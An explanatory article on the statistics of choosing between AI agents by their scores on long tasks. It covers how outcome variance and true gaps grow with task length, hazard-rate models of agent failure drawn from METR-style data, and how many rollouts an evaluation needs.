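# Choosing between policies on long tasks: how outcome variance grows with task length and what it does to selection

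## Background: policies, returns and picking the best scorer

Outcome-based selection means running each candidate AI agent on a task, recording how it did, and keeping the one with the best results. Companies do this when they choose a model to handle their orders, and researchers do it when they rank models on a benchmark. Results rarely depend on the agent alone. The number of customers varies, suppliers deliver late, and a language model, which picks its words partly at random, can take a different route through the same task on every attempt. Part of each score is therefore luck, so choosing the top scorer partly selects for luck.

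How much of a score comes from luck depends partly on the length of the task. An agent that runs a shop for a year has thousands of chances to be lucky or unlucky, far more than an agent that answers one question. But a year also gives the better shopkeeper more time to pull ahead, so long tasks are not necessarily worse tests.

### Agents, runs and returns

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning (how agents learn by trial and error), describes policies as either deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation, or stochastic, drawing an action at random from a set of probabilities. When the agent is built on a language model, the policy includes the model, its tools and the program around it, since changing any of these can change what the agent does.

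Agent A and agent B are two such policies. Each runs a small simulated shop, starting with 500 dollars, and orders stock, sets prices and pays bills every day. After H days the simulation stops and an examiner reads the balance. One complete run is a *rollout*, often also called an *episode* or *trajectory*. H is the *horizon*, the number of steps or the time from the start of the rollout to the outcome that the examiner scores.

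The *return* is the total reward that one rollout earns. If each day's reward is that day's profit or loss, then

R = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H),

and the final balance is 500 dollars plus R. Both agents start with the same sum, so ranking them by balance or by R gives the same order, and the balance itself can serve as the return. Some researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reads a factor of 1 − 1/T as an expectation that the agent will last about T steps, so a factor of 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps. When the length of the task is fixed and known, no discount is necessary.

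*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models the same job of running 20 vending machines and one shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan. The score is net assets at the end, meaning cash plus unexpired stock at cost. Buying stock doesn't change this figure, so only sales, running costs, fines and spoilage do. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an earlier test with a single machine, ended each run after at most 2,000 messages instead of a set number of days, so simulated time differed between models.

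The unit used to count H matters for the same reason. Over the same 180 days in AutoVend, the model Kimi K3 made 517 tool calls on average and GPT-6.1 Sol made 3,950. If luck comes mainly from daily demand, their tasks were equally long, but if it comes mainly from the agent's own mistakes, GPT-6.1 Sol had many more chances to make them.

The *expected return* of a policy is its average return over an unlimited number of rollouts. Suppose that H is 100 and that agent A makes 6 dollars a day on average, while agent B makes 5. Their expected final balances are then 1,100 and 1,000 dollars, so the *true gap* between them is 100 dollars. The *variance* is the average squared distance of a single rollout's return from the expected return. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is in dollars, and we assume it is 200 for both agents.

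Averaging n independent rollouts gives a steadier figure. The typical error of that average, called the *standard error*, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts, so it is 200 dollars with one rollout, 100 with four and 50 with sixteen.

### A score is a true value plus noise

Only the inventor of an example knows the expected returns. Everyone else sees scores, and a score is a sum:

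score = true value + noise.

The true value is the policy's expected return on the task. The noise averages to zero over many repetitions, and its typical size is the standard error. A flaw in the test itself, such as a simulator whose customers ignore prices, causes a different kind of error that more rollouts won't remove.

Suppose the examiner runs each agent twice and gets these four scores, in dollars:

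| Rollout | True value | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, first run | 1,100 | +90 | 1,190 |
| Agent A, second run | 1,100 | −250 | 850 |
| Agent B, first run | 1,000 | +310 | 1,310 |
| Agent B, second run | 1,000 | −120 | 880 |

Agent B, the weaker of the two, has the highest score. Comparing averages would also favor B, whose mean is 1,095 against A's 1,020. The largest noise value in the table is about one and a half standard deviations, which is not unusual. If the noise is normally distributed, B will beat A in about 36% of comparisons with one rollout each.

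The examiner who now hires agent B chooses the worse agent and also overestimates what it will earn. B will earn 100 dollars less per run than A would have, and 95 dollars less than B's own observed average. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats these two quantities separately because one can occur without the other. The loss from a wrong choice is zero exactly when the chosen option is the best one, but even then its score can be higher than its true average.

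Smith and Winkler named this overestimate in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). A candidate chosen for its high estimate tends to do worse than that estimate, because selection favours candidates whose estimates are too high by chance. This happens even when every estimate is unbiased, and the expected shortfall can be substantial. Murphy notes that the effect is also called maximization bias in reinforcement learning. The expected value of the highest of several noisy scores is at least as large as the highest of their expected values.

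Real scores can be as hard to interpret as the invented ones. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan, GLM-5.3-Flash with 148,000 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 134,000, with standard deviations of about 34,000, 17,000 and 27,000. The standard error of the difference between two averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For GLM and DeepSeek it is about 18,000 yuan, which is larger than the 14,500 yuan difference between them. GPT-6.1 Sol leads GLM by 161,000 yuan with a standard error of about 22,000, so three runs per model were enough to determine first place but not second.

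These standard errors are rough because they come from only three runs. They also leave out variation between random seeds, since Shi and colleagues ran all the models in one frozen world with the same seed. The scatter therefore comes from the agents' own random choices and the customer demand that followed from them. When Shi and colleagues varied the seed for a simple rule-based program, its result changed by only about 1%.

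Single runs can mislead even when the averages are far apart. In Backlund and Petersson's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini each had five runs, starting with $500. Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average and o3-mini with $907, but o3-mini finished above $500 in four runs and Sonnet in only three. So o3-mini finished with more money in at least 8 of the 25 possible pairings of a Sonnet run with an o3-mini run.

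### Three places where outcomes do the selecting

The clearest example is choosing which agent to deploy. A buyer runs a few candidates on some rollouts and deploys the one that scores best. The buyer also uses the winner's score to forecast what the agent will earn, so the optimizer's curse affects the budget as well as the choice. Public rankings inform such decisions. For instance, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists each model's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

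Developers select far more often. They compare checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training), prompts, tools and designs, keep whatever scores best, and start the next round from there. If they reuse the same test tasks, every comparison is another chance to pick something that scored well by luck. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites work in which noise in the selection criterion did harm comparable in size to the real differences between learning algorithms. One guard is to choose on one set of tasks and measure on another, because luck on the first set does not carry over to the second. The research organisation METR describes such a routine on the page where it publishes its tests of AI models, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff pick the surrounding program for a new model on a small development set, then do six independent runs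 on each task of a separate, larger test set.

Reinforcement learning on final results is also a form of selection, but it selects among tendencies within one policy rather than among finished agents. In the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, the learner samples a rollout, adds up the rewards and adjusts the policy's parameters so that the actions taken become more likely if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a heatwave empties agent A's drinks shelf and raises its final balance. If the balance is the only signal, the update encourages every decision in that run, including a bad order of sandwiches that went stale. Nobody reviews the score before the update, so the noise passes directly into the next version of the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) studies this kind of setting, where the learner sees the states and actions but receives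 only the cumulative reward when the episode ends.

### Running a candidate or reading another's records

So far, each agent's score has come from its own runs. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which Murphy describes as rolling out the policy and averaging the returns. He notes the usual drawback, that the variance is very high because each return is a sum of many random rewards. Rollouts also cost money. Most runs of Vending-Bench took 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In a real shop, a bad candidate would also lose money during the test.

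The alternative is to use records that already exist. Suppose agent A has run the shop for 50 episodes and the log holds every order, price and sale. An analyst can try to estimate from this log what agent B would have earned. A is then the *behaviour policy*, which produced the episodes, and B is the *target policy*, whose return the analyst wants to estimate. Because B would have acted differently, the analyst gives each episode an importance weight based on how likely its actions are under B relative to A. The result is still a true value plus noise, but the size of the noise now depends on how much the two policies differ as well as on the number of episodes. The log also has no evidence about how drinks sell at three dollars if A never charged more than two.

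A simulator built from records has the same gap. Shi and colleagues fitted customer demand to six months of sales from 99 real machines, but they set the customers' price sensitivity themselves and did not check it against data. Any agent can be run in such a simulator as often as the budget allows, but its earnings from changing prices depend partly on that assumed sensitivity.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

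METR uses the word *horizon* differently. A model's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time of tasks that the model finishes half the time. To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to human time, and reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. There are about 230 tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and each is scored only as a pass or a fail.

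A model's 50% time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon is a property of the model and rises as models improve, whereas the horizon H is a property of the task and stays at 100 days whoever runs the shop. The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model may not have an even chance on each one. On tasks close to its time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty about whether it will succeed therefore comes from which task it gets, and repeating the same task would not reduce that uncertainty.

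METR also does not count repetition as length. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Running the shop is harder to divide, because Monday's order determines what is on the shelf on Thursday, and a mistake can affect the agent for weeks.

### Which grows faster?

If the two agents run their shops for 200 days instead of 100 and A keeps its advantage of one dollar a day, the true gap doubles from 100 to 200 dollars. The noise will probably grow too. The longer test distinguishes the agents more reliably than the shorter one if the noise less than doubles, and less reliably if it more than doubles. How much the noise grows depends on how one day's luck affects later days.

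The steady dollar a day is also an assumption. Shi and colleagues compared days 16 to 45 with days 136 to 165 and found that daily growth in assets was lower in the later period in 13 of their 15 runs. An early lead may widen, hold or fade. Whether results can pick out the better policy on a long task therefore depends on which grows faster with task length, the true gap or the noise, and not on length alone.

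## Working out how noise grows with task length

The number of rollouts that the examiner needs shows whether the true gap or the noise grows faster with task length. If both agents have return variance V and the examiner runs each of them n times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2V/n). Suppose the examiner wants the true gap, Δ, to be twice that standard error. Solving for n gives

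n = 8V/Δ².

A proper power calculation would replace the "twice" with a number that suits the examiner's tolerance for mistakes, but this would change n by the same factor at every length. n falls with task length if V grows more slowly than Δ², and rises if V grows faster.

### A steady advantage with independent noise

Agent A again earns δ = 1 dollar a day more than agent B on average. Let each day's profit also have a random part with a standard deviation σ of 20 dollars, and let one day's luck have no effect on the next. The variances of independent quantities add up, so

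V = σ² + σ² + … + σ² = Hσ².

After 100 days V is 40,000 and the standard deviation is 200 dollars, as in the earlier example. The true gap is Hδ, and therefore

n = 8Hσ²/(Hδ)² = 8σ²/(δ²H).

The examiner needs 32 rollouts per agent at 100 days, 16 at 200 and 8 at 400, which is 3,200 simulated days per agent at each length. In this case, a long run is equivalent to several short runs joined end to end, so the examiner can choose the length for other reasons, such as the overhead of starting a run.

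### One decision followed by unrelated noise

Now let the agents differ in only one respect. In the first week A negotiates a rebate of 100 dollars from a supplier and B does not, and from then on they run their shops equally well. The true gap stays at D = 100 dollars however long the test lasts, while the variance still grows as Hσ², so

n = 8Hσ²/D².

That is 32 rollouts at 100 days, 64 at 200 and 128 at 400. Total simulated days per agent grow as H², from 3,200 to 51,200. If the supplier pays the rebate by day 10, a test that stops on day 10 needs only four rollouts, because the later days add only noise.

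### The variance recursion

Both calculations assume that a day's luck changes only that day's profit. Sobel gave a rule that does not need this assumption. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, considered tasks in which the future depends on the past only through the current state, such as today's stock and cash. For a fixed policy, the variance V(s) of the return from state s is

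V(s) = θ(s) + β² × (average of V over the possible next states).

Here β is the discount factor, and θ(s) is the variance, across the possible next states, of the current reward plus the discounted expected return afterwards. The rule follows from the law of total variance, which splits any variance into the variance of the conditional averages and the average of the conditional variances. For a task of fixed length, the analyst applies the rule backwards from the last step, after which nothing can vary.

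In Sobel's example, an agent waits in a state that gives no reward. Each period it has a 20% chance of moving to a state that gives a reward of 10 per period forever, which is worth 20 when β is 0.5. The expected return from waiting is 3.33. The one-step variance θ is 11.11, and the agent remains in the waiting state with probability 0.8, so the variance of the return is V = 11.11 + 0.25 × 0.8 × V, which gives V = 13.89. Another policy leaves the waiting state at once for a certain return of 3. Waiting has the higher expected return by 0.33, but its standard deviation is 3.7, so an evaluator who saw only the returns would need about 500 rollouts of the waiting policy before the gap was twice the standard error.

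Without discounting, the recursion becomes a sum. By a lemma in *UCB Momentum Q-learning* (2021), the variance of the total reward equals the expected sum of the one-step variances along the episode. Each step's contribution depends on how much chance at that step changes the expected final result, which may be far more than it changes that day's profit. The sum needs no extra term for correlation between days, because if a bad Monday makes a bad Tuesday more likely, Monday's contribution already includes the expected loss on Tuesday.

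An analyst who doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate the variance from many episodes. In *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018) treat the squared error of each one-step prediction as a reward and the squared discount factor as the discount. The older method estimates the average squared return and subtracts the square of the average return. On a chain of four states, its variance estimates initially fell well below zero, which is impossible for a variance, when the estimate of the average return adjusted ten times faster than the estimate of the average squared return.

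### Shocks that persist

A customer who switches to another shop may never come back. To model this, let each day bring a random and permanent change in daily profit, with standard deviation σ. A change that arrives with k days left alters the expected final balance by k times its size, so its contribution to the variance is k²σ². Adding these up gives

V = σ²(1² + 2² + … + H²) ≈ σ²H³/3.

The true gap is still Hδ, so n ≈ 8σ²H/(3δ²). Doubling the length now doubles the number of rollouts, even though A keeps its average advantage of a dollar a day. Even a σ of 34 cents produces the same 200-dollar standard deviation after 100 days as 20 dollars of independent daily noise. At that σ, the examiner needs 32 rollouts at 100 days, 64 at 200 and 127 at 400.

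Most shocks fade, however. If 90% of each shock remains the next day, its total effect on the balance is about ten times its initial size. The variance grows with the cube of H only while the run is short compared with the time a shock takes to fade. In a run much longer than ten days, nearly all the shocks have had their full effect, so the variance again grows in proportion to H, and extra length again makes it easier to pick the better policy.

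Luck can also cover a whole run. One rollout may place the shop in a busy town and another in a quiet one, which makes all the days of a run resemble each other. Daley, White and Machado (2024), in *Compound Returns Reduce Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for steps that all have the same variance κ and the same correlation ρ with one another. Without discounting it is

V = (1 − ρ)Hκ + ρH²κ.

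This formula was derived for the one-step prediction errors of a learning agent, but the algebra is the same for daily profits. The variance grows linearly with H if there is no correlation, and as H² if the correlation is perfect. Even a small correlation matters. If κ is 400, a ρ of 0.01 doubles the variance at 100 days and raises n from 32 to 64. As the test gets longer, n falls toward 8ρκ/δ², which is 32, but never below it, because only more rollouts can average out the choice of town. Negative correlation, as when customers who stock up on Monday buy less on Tuesday, makes the variance grow more slowly than Hσ².

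### What discounting does

Discounting limits how much noise can accumulate. With independent daily noise, the variance cannot exceed σ²/(1 − β²), which is about 50 days' worth for β = 0.99. A steady advantage of a dollar a day also levels off, at 100 dollars. The number of rollouts needed then falls to 16 and stays there, so a discounted score from an endless run is about as informative as the plain balance after 200 days. Discounting is more useful when the agents differ in one early decision, in which case the examiner never needs more than about 16 rollouts, however long the run.

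Discounting changes what the comparison measures. At β = 0.99, a dollar earned on day 100 counts for only 37 cents, so an agent that spends early to earn more later may lose a comparison that it would win on the final balance.

### Outcomes that compound

An agent that reinvests all its money multiplies its balance each day by some random factor. If the factors are independent and their logarithms are normal with standard deviation σ, the average of the squared factor is exp(σ²) times the square of the average factor. Over H days these ratios multiply to exp(Hσ²). Subtracting 1 gives the squared relative spread, meaning the variance divided by the square of the expected balance:

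V/(expected balance)² = exp(Hσ²) − 1.

With σ = 0.1, or swings of about 10% a day, the squared relative spread is 1.7 after 100 days, so the standard deviation is 1.3 times the expected balance. After 500 days the squared relative spread is 147 and the standard deviation is 12 times the expected balance. Only about 13% of runs then finish above the expected balance, because a few very large results raise that average.

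The true gap between the agents compounds too. Suppose agent A's expected growth rate is one percentage point a day higher than B's. The gap in dollars grows rapidly, but it can never exceed A's expected balance, and A's standard deviation is soon many times larger than that balance. The examiner needs about 20 rollouts to tell the agents apart at 100 days and about 600 at 500 days.

Taking logarithms solves this problem because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The log balance has variance Hσ², and the gap between the policies grows steadily with H, as in a shop with a steady advantage and independent noise. The examiner then needs 8 rollouts at 100 days and 2 at 500.

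But the average log balance measures typical growth, so it can rank agents differently than expected dollars do. Suppose an agent's balance is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 40% each day. Its expected balance grows by 5% a day, but one gain and one loss together leave it with 90% of what it had, so its balance typically shrinks over time. Compared with an agent that earns a certain 1% a day, it has a higher expected balance but a lower average log balance. The average log balance is probably the better guide for an owner with a single shop. A company that pools the profits of thousands of independent shops has more reason to use the expected balance, at least over short periods. The average log balance is also undefined if an agent's balance can fall to zero, because zero has no logarithm.

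### Pass or fail with a constant hazard

Many tests record only whether the agent finished the task. Let λ be the hazard rate, the chance per unit of task length that the run fails irrecoverably. If λ is the same from start to finish, the chance of success is

p = exp(−λH).

The return is 1 or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, and this is never above 1/4. But the true gap between the two agents' success rates can shrink to nearly zero, because both agents pass nearly all very short tasks and fail nearly all very long ones.

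For two agents whose hazard rates differ by a small amount d, the gap in success rates is approximately dH·exp(−λH). Putting this and the variance into the formula for n gives

n = 8(exp(λH) − 1)/(d²H²).

Write x for λH. The length that needs the fewest rollouts is the one that makes (eˣ − 1)/x² smallest, and setting the derivative to zero gives x = 2(1 − e⁻ˣ). The solution is x ≈ 1.59, where the success rate is e⁻¹·⁵⁹, or about 20%. Tasks that the agents pass half the time need about 35% more rollouts. For hazards of 0.010 and 0.012 per step, the numbers are:

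| Steps (H) | A passes | B passes | Rollouts per agent | Total steps per agent, if every run goes to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 2,323 | 23,000 |
| 50 | 61% | 55% | 584 | 29,000 |
| 145 | 23% | 18% | 372 | 54,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2,021 | 1,010,000 |

The last column rises from top to bottom. An examiner with a limited number of rollouts should choose tasks with a success rate near 20%, but one with limited running time should choose short tasks. An hour spent running tasks with a 20% success rate gives only about 41% as much information as an hour spent on very short tasks. This disadvantage comes from looking only at the final result. If the hazard is constant, an examiner who records when each failure happens and stops the run immediately gets the same information per hour at any task length.

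The mathematics comes from *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922), which analyzes an experiment at Rothamsted. Researchers repeatedly halved the concentration of a soil sample and checked each plate for protozoa. A plate is sterile if it receives no organism, just as a run succeeds if it has no fatal error, and the amount of soil on the plate corresponds to task length. If p is the proportion of sterile plates, each plate adds p(log p)²/(1 − p) to the precision of the estimate. In Fisher's table of this quantity for successive halvings, the two largest values are 0.626 at p = 0.135 and 0.582 at p = 0.368, on either side of the peak at 20%.

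*Optimal design of dilution experiments under volume constraints* (Zolghadr and Zuyev, 2012) gives the exact optimal design for an experiment that counts blood stem cells by injecting doses into 30 mice. If there is plenty of material, the best dose is 1.59/λ, where λ is the average number of cells per unit of volume. If material is scarce, small equal doses are better, just as short tasks are better for an examiner who has little time.

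The same expression applies to compounding balances when two agents' growth rates barely differ, with Hσ² in place of λH. Comparing final balances distinguishes such agents best after about 1.59/σ² days, or 159 days when σ is 0.1.

How far these results hold for AI agents depends on whether the hazard is constant. The 20% figure stays the same if the hazard rises or falls as a power of time, provided that the agents differ only in how fast they move along the same curve. But short tasks lose their advantage if the hazard grows in proportion to the time already spent. Very short tasks are then almost useless, and the tasks that give the most information per hour are those the agents pass about 42% of the time.

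### Do AI agents have a constant hazard?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that an agent's chance of success falls roughly exponentially with task length. METR had found that agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, and Ord showed that an exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The explanation would be that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

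If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about a third, of its 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models. Agents therefore fail short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts. The human results didn't fit a constant hazard either. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

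In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. New fits to METR's data used the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. Ord also warned against extrapolating, because the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit almost equally well, but the Weibull gives a 99% time horizon one twentieth as long as METR's.

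These curves compare different tasks, so they don't establish that the hazard falls *during* a task, a serious problem that Ord's first essay raised in a footnote. Suppose half of the tasks at each length have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 2 per hour. The average success rate is then 52% on one-hour tasks and 42% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 52% at one hour would give only 27% at two. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because most of the two-hour tasks that an agent completes are easy ones.

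In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that such curves can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely they are measured. Repeating the same task provides some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a task twice as it is to pass a task of double the length once. Passing twice is less likely than passing the longer task if the hazard falls, and more likely if it rises. When Zhao applied this test to METR's individual runs, none of the main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard. Comparing runs from separate batches gave evidence of a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data set, and for three of the five models that could be compared this way in the newer one. But this result is fragile, because there was no such evidence for any of the ten strongest models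 in the newer data when the analysis included only tasks whose human times METR had measured directly.

It also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a chain of 48. With gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the short-task level. These are small models on an artificial task, but the experiment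 shows directly that a step can become harder just because the task around it is longer, an effect that a buyer who tests agents only on short tasks would miss.

Other experiments also suggest that long tasks are harder than a constant hazard implies. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine mostly older models on four kinds of synthetic task. A constant failure rate per step fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal reads this as a rising hazard, but the average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal also found that such runs rarely recovered. The average would therefore fall even if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant. The success rates are better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87%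 of 8-step tool-use tasks, so a constant hazard predicts about 76% at 16 steps, but the model completed only 13%.

One possible mechanism is that an agent's mistakes make later mistakes more likely, because the agent reads its own faulty output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Its authors read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They note that deciding which steps were correct is subjective on such tasks.

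Human time may also be a poor measure of task length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten models tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score, with partial credit, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) considers the link between human time and failure too weak for a meaningful time horizon if doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. The multiplier was about 1.8 on METR's original tasks. Under a constant hazard, it would be 3 for an agent that succeeds half the time before the doubling.

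A constant hazard is therefore a reasonable first guess for planning a test, but the evidence doesn't support using it to predict results at untested lengths. In particular, many short tasks may not be able to replace a few long ones.

### Finding out which pattern a task follows

If the log includes a running score, the examiner can look for these patterns without new rollouts. Treating each day h as the end of the test, the examiner calculates the variance of the balance across rollouts and the difference between the two agents' average balances. When both are plotted against h on logarithmic axes, growth as a power of h appears as a straight line whose slope is that power.

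| Kind of task | Slope of variance | Slope of true gap | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady advantage, independent noise | 1 | 1 | fall as 1/H |
| One early decision, then noise | 1 | 0 | rise as H |
| Steady advantage, lasting shocks | 3 | 1 | rise as H |
| Steady advantage, luck shared by a whole run | from 1 toward 2 | 1 | fall, then level off |
| Compounding | keeps getting steeper | keeps getting steeper | fall, then rise exponentially |
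| Pass or fail, constant hazard | rises, then falls | rises, then falls | fewest near 20% success |

Measuring the standard deviation early in the task can distinguish tasks that have the same standard deviation at the end. In the example, it is 100 dollars on day 25, 141 on day 50 and 200 on day 100 if the noise is independent, but 26, 71 and 200 if the shocks are lasting. For a compounding balance, the variance of the logarithm is a better check than the variance in dollars because it should grow linearly with time. The variance in dollars depends on rare, very large results that a small sample usually misses.

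A variance estimated from ten rollouts is typically off by nearly 50%. Because every point on the curve comes from the same ten runs, even a smooth curve can be wrong along its whole length. The curve for the gap between policies is even harder to estimate, since measuring that gap is the problem we started with. Knowing where an advantage would come from helps predict how the gap will grow. Better daily pricing should keep widening it, but a better opening contract may not.

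A truncated long run can also differ from a short one. An agent that knows the shop closes on day 100 may still be buying stock on day 50, when an agent in a 50-day test would be selling everything off. Counting unsold stock in the score, as AutoVend does, removes some of this difference. For pass-or-fail tasks, Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. Comparing a few rollouts at the shorter length with the truncated ones will show whether the two match.

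## Calculating how many rollouts separate two agents

The formula n = 8V/Δ² gives too few rollouts for a reliable test. With that many rollouts, the true gap is only twice the standard error, so a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect it only about half the time.

A full calculation has five steps: setting the smallest gap that matters, estimating the variances from a pilot, choosing the error rates, computing n and converting n to a cost. The smallest gap that matters, Δ, should come from the decision. If switching from agent B to agent A is worthwhile only when A earns at least 100 dollars more over 100 days, Δ is 100 dollars. An examiner who instead uses the gap from a few trial runs may plan far too small a test, because luck can make that gap look large. The pilot is a small set of rollouts used to estimate v_A and v_B, the variances of each agent's return from a single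 rollout.

The calculation requires choosing a false-positive rate and a power. The false-positive rate is the chance of declaring a difference between equally good agents, and most researchers set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a true gap of size Δ, and it is usually set at 80%.

### The formula

If each agent has n rollouts, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s = √((v_A + v_B)/n). When the agents are equally good, the observed difference is larger than 1.96s in one direction or the other only 5% of the time, so the examiner declares a winner only beyond that point. When the true gap is Δ, the observed differences center on Δ, and 80% of them are above Δ − 0.84s. The power is therefore 80% when Δ − 0.84s equals 1.96s, or Δ = 2.8s. Solving for n gives

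n = (1.96 + 0.84)²(v_A + v_B)/Δ².

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula this way for tests of language models. The squared bracket, about 7.85, depends only on the error rates. The two variances add because luck affects both agents. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of rollouts. For instance, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect a two-percentage-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

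In the shop, both standard deviations are 200 dollars, so each variance is 40,000 and n is 7.85 × 80,000/10,000, or 63 rollouts per agent. An exact calculation gives 64, because the examiner has to estimate the variance. Raising the power to 90% requires about 84 rollouts per agent, and lowering the false-positive rate to 1% as well requires about 119.

Comparing two agents with 63 rollouts each takes 12,600 simulated days. If each rollout used 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours, like most runs of Vending-Bench, the comparison would use about 3 billion tokens and 630 to 1,260 hours of running time.

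### A pass-or-fail example

For a pass-or-fail task, the variances are p_A(1 − p_A) and p_B(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the agents' chances of success. Suppose agent A has a constant hazard of 0.10 per hour and agent B has one of 0.11.

| Task length | A passes | B passes | Rollouts per agent | Agent-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90.5% | 89.6% | 17,400 | 17,000 |
| 16 hours | 20.2% | 17.2% | 2,700 | 43,000 |
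| 50 hours | 0.7% | 0.4% | 12,000 | 600,000 |

As in the earlier hazard example, a success rate near 20% keeps the number of rollouts low, but their total running time is about two and a half times as high for 16-hour tasks as for one-hour tasks. For 50-hour tasks, almost every run fails and the two agents' success rates differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

These agent-hour figures assume that every run continues to the end and that the agent takes as long as the task's stated length. If length means human working time, as in Ord's model, an agent that works faster than a human needs fewer hours. Stopping each run at its first fatal error would reduce the 600,000 hours to about 120,000, if the examiner could recognize the error immediately.

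All three tests need many rollouts because a hazard of 0.11 is only slightly worse than 0.10. If B's hazard were 0.20, about 250 one-hour rollouts per agent would be enough. Someone who doesn't know the success rates can set both variances to their maximum of 1/4, which gives n = 3.9/Δ², or about 1,570 rollouts per agent for a gap of five percentage points.

### New tasks or more runs of the same task

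These calculations treat every rollout as an independent sample of what the examiner wants to know. Most tests consist of several tasks, and runs of the same task resemble each other. With T tasks and R runs of each, the variance of an agent's average score is

σ²_task/T + σ²_run/(TR).

Here σ²_task is the variance of the agent's expected score across tasks, and σ²_run is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term, whereas more tasks reduce both. Miller considers an agent whose chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, so that σ²_task is 1/12 and σ²_run averages 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, running it four times reduces it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

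If the total number of rollouts is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so it is best to use as many different tasks as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 rollouts and a task variance five times the run variance. Spreading the rollouts over 100 tasks instead of 10 makes the standard error 68% smaller. In the paper's own experiments, most with 64 runs per question, the task variance was between about 0.4 and 3.4 times the run variance. The ratio was lowest for GPT-4o on the hardest questions of GAIA, a test of tool use and reasoning, where about 70% of the variance was between runs of the same question.

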